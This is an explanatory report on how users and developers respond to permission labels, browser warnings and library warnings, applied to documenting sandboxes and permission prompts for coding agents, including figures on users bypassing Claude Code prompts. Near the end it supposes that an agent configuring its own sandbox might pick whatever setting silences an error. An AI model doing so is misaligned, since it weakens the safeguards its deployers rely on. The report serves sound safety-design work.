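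People found it especially hard to work out what an app could *not* do. When asked whether a familiar app could send text messages without their knowledge, only 9 of 25 observed users answered correctly, no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose app lacked that permission, 11 thought it could send messages, including one who had done some Android programming. To answer correctly, they had to know that there was a separate permission for text messages. Similarly, a deployer who reads "restricts shell commands" may not infer that the agent's built-in file tools are exempt.

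Some users don't know about permissions, some know about them but don't understand them well, and some understand them but have never acted on them. Of the 25 observed users, 5 both knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and 2 of those 5 had cancelled an installation because of them. The other three may never have come across a suspicious app.

The few who understand can still help the rest. Six of the 25 had learned about an app's permissions from user reviews or news articles. A detailed security page that hardly anyone reads may therefore be worth writing if its readers include reviewers or the administrator who configures a whole company's laptops.

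Felt and colleagues recommend describing risks instead of resources. For a coding agent, "commands can read your server keys" would follow this advice better than "default read access: entire disk". They also recommend hiding permissions that pose no clear risk, because needless warnings teach people to ignore all warnings.

### Browser warnings

People take much more notice of some browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed how users responded to about 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome, using data that users had agreed to share with the browser makers. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked past.

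| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of the six warnings more often than not, which contradicts the common belief that they ignore security messages. The malware and fake-site warnings were almost always right. Identity warnings are less reliable because the cause is often a mistake by the site's owner rather than an attacker intercepting the connection.

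The large gap between the two identity warnings suggests that design matters, but the browsers also differed in other ways. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome warned again on every visit. Someone who left one faulty site and visited another nine times would therefore have clicked past 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also refused to open some important sites if their identity check failed. Users would probably have heeded warnings on those sites, so the absence of these warnings might explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox's figure also comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all in pre-release versions.

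Later experiments compared warning designs within Chrome. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, report that a design that steered people towards the safe choice greatly increased the share who followed the warning, but didn't significantly improve their understanding of it. Such a design is good enough when one choice is right for nearly everyone, but it helps less when a deployer has to decide which hosts an agent may contact, because the right answer depends on the task.

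Akhawe and Felt also have evidence on where to put information. Chrome stated the specific identity problem in the main text of its warning, and the share of users who continued ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for one from an unknown issuer. Firefox put these details behind a link and in a later dialog. Nobody in the sample opened the link, and the type of problem made little difference to how many people confirmed the dialog. Users clicked Chrome's own link to a fuller explanation on only 1.6% of warnings. If a framework's documentation puts a decisive limit behind a "Learn more" link, almost nobody is likely to find it.

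Requiring more clicks to bypass a warning did not clearly deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through whatever remains. If so, a second confirmation prompt before an agent leaves its sandbox would add little protection.

Technical skill may not help either. Linux users clicked past 35% of Firefox's fake-site warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. Linux gives no special protection against handing a password to a fake site, so one possible explanation is that its users are more confident. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and the data don't include users' skills. Still, an author can't assume that programmers will read warnings more carefully than others.

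### What developers copy

Developers often look for documentation when something doesn't work. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), on how the sources developers consult affect their code. Fifty-four people with Android experience each attempted four programming tasks, such as storing a password or opening a secure connection. One group could use only the official documentation, another only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, a third only two books, and a fourth anything they liked. Each group attempted a little over 50 tasks in total.

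| Source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |

Participants given the official documentation produced as many secure solutions as those given Stack Overflow, but they mostly failed to finish. The Stack Overflow group finished more tasks, though often insecurely. In a real job, a developer who is stuck would look elsewhere. Many of the participants who could choose their sources read the official pages first, then copied code from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

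Warnings in the copied material had limited effect. Participants visited 41 relevant Stack Overflow discussions, 20 of which contained working code. In 10 of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only 3 of the 10 mentioned the security implications. Some participants recognised the danger and used the code anyway, including one who remarked, "I know this is a very bad idea".

Most participants were students limited to 20 to 30 minutes per task, although the 14 professionals were no better at security. The results for books suggest that security and ease of use don't have to conflict. Acar and colleagues recommend that official documentation include more secure examples that developers can copy directly, based on problems people ask about.

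For a sandbox, that would mean publishing a complete settings file that hides common key files, approves no hosts and stops the agent if the sandbox can't start. It would also mean publishing a narrow fix for each common failure, such as a package manager that can't reach its registry. Otherwise the deployer may find a forum answer that fixes the problem by turning the sandbox off.

### Warnings from the library itself

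A library can warn developers when they use it unsafely, instead of waiting for them to look something up. Gorski and colleagues tested this with PyCrypto, an encryption library for Python. Its default encryption mode was insecure, and its documentation didn't warn about this. They modified the library so that running a program with a weak method printed the risk, the line responsible, safer code to copy and instructions for silencing the warning.

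The 53 participants, nearly all professional developers, had to create and store an encryption key and encrypt some text. The warning appeared in 11 cases, and in 8 of them the developer then made the code secure. With the unmodified library, developers fixed only 1 of 22 comparable cases.

That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the paper's 73% figure comes from only those 11 cases. Five other people saw a warning and left the study before finishing. If all five had kept their insecure code, the success rate would have been about half, still far above the rate with the unmodified library. The warnings also covered only about half of the insecure solutions, because developers made other mistakes that the modified library didn't check for.

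The conditions favoured the warnings, which were correct, concerned code the developer had just written and came with a fix. Participants were also given a story about users in physical danger to encourage them to write secure code. Gorski and colleagues tested only people's first encounters with the warning and left its effect after weeks of use for later research. In a follow-up, *Listen to Developers!* (2020), they asked 25 professional developers in focus groups what such a message should contain, because they had based the original design on advice about warnings for ordinary users.

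### Bypassed prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's usage figures show that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, start with permission prompts bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Of all users, 62% had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

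Many users wrote very broad rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code and so is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of all users with a rule that made the prompts largely meaningless could be about 48% or about 24%.

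The figures don't establish whether having "dangerously" in the name of the option that skips the prompts deters people. The warning may have put many people off, but nobody knows how many sessions would have started this way if the option had a milder name. The figure also counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for a large part of it, and someone who has saved the option in a shortcut no longer reads the name.

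The figures also don't record why people bypass the prompts. Some may be tired of them or may never have thought about the risk. Others, counted in the same total, may be following Anthropic's advice to use the option only in an isolated environment. Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards the bypass, but this is a single company's experience, reported in an announcement that promotes auto mode.

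The broad interpreter rules may reflect a misunderstanding. A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` has no alarming name and looks like permission for a single program. Far more people allowed an interpreter than allowed everything outright, perhaps because they didn't realise how similar the two are. They may also have known this and allowed the interpreter because they used Python a lot. To find out, someone would have to ask the users or show a random subset of them an explanation when they create the rule.

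Auto mode suspends such rules whatever the motive, but people who had already set a different default mode kept it when auto mode became the standard. A new default mainly protects people who never set their own, and some of those at greatest risk had already set theirs to bypass the prompts.

### What agent developers disclose

Deployers can't act on limits that nobody has published. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of public information on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

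| Public information | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Any information on third-party testing | 7 |
| Bug bounty or way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |

Reports on the underlying model aren't enough to judge an agent's safety, which also depends on its tools, permissions and memory. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the indexed agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety tests of the whole agent for only 4 of those. Products for building company agents had the largest share of safety entries left empty, at 66%. Their makers often supplied optional protections and left customers to set them up.

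These figures describe what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. An agent with no documented sandbox may still run in one. Staufer and colleagues invited every company to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents that only write code and development frameworks such as smolagents, so it is weak evidence about those products.

A completed entry can still be uninformative. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, but its sandbox page omits the kernel assumption. HubSpot reports that an outside company tested its agents for security weaknesses but gives no methods or results.

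The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found much more public information about what agents could do than about their safety. The selection rules changed considerably between editions, so comparing their totals wouldn't show whether disclosure has improved.

### When a default does more than a warning

PyCrypto's developers could have prevented some of the mistakes in Gorski's experiment by making a secure encryption mode the default. A safe default protects people who read nothing, so it is better whenever most deployers need the same setting. When changing a default would break existing programs, a warning that includes a fix is a reasonable second choice.

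Refusing to continue works best when the software itself can detect that something is wrong. Browsers show an error page that the user can't bypass when they are certain of an attack, and a warning when it might be a false alarm. A framework can likewise detect with certainty that a required sandbox component is missing. If it only prints a warning and runs the agent without the component, the developer may miss the warning among the agent's other output, but they will notice if the agent doesn't start. The error message should include the command that installs the component, because people have a reason to turn the sandbox off if the problem is hard to fix.

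Software can sometimes also block the dangerous part without asking the user. When an otherwise good page tried to load something from a malicious site, Firefox silently blocked that item, whereas Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. Akhawe and Felt think people who trusted the page might not have believed Chrome's warning. An agent framework can similarly refuse one connection and let the agent continue its task.

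Text is still necessary for facts that the software can't determine and for limits that the author can't remove. A framework can't determine which of the laptop's files would do the most damage if they leaked, or whether an approved server will pass data on. It also can't make the agent's edits safe to run without review.

### What remains untested for agents

People very probably tire of agents' prompts as they do of browser warnings. Chrome's users clicked past the most common identity error fastest and most often, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts. The low click-through rates for malware warnings probably don't apply to agents. Those warnings were rare and nearly always right, and users usually lost little by leaving the site. An agent's prompts are frequent and mostly concern harmless commands, and refusing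 one can hold up the work. They are more like Chrome's identity warning, which users clicked past 70% of the time.

The experiments with PyCrypto and Android involved only human programmers, so it is less clear whether the results on copied code apply when an agent does the reading. A developer may now ask an agent to configure its own sandbox, and the agent may be the only reader of the documentation. It might follow every warning on a long page, or choose whichever setting makes the error go away. A console message like Gorski's would give it instructions both for fixing the code and for silencing the warning.

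Felt and colleagues studied short permission labels, and Acar and colleagues studied instructions for programming tasks. Neither group tested the kind of text found on a security page, so their results don't show whether a deployer who reads a precise list of a sandbox's limits will configure it better than one who reads "runs code in a secure sandbox".

A framework author could test this with little effort by randomly giving each new deployer one of the two descriptions, then asking whether a command in the sandbox can read the server keys, whether the agent's built-in tools can, and what happens if the sandbox fails to start. Checking the settings each person then chose would be even more informative, because people may act on a warning they don't understand. Two of the five observed Android users who had turned down an app over its permissions could explain hardly any of them.
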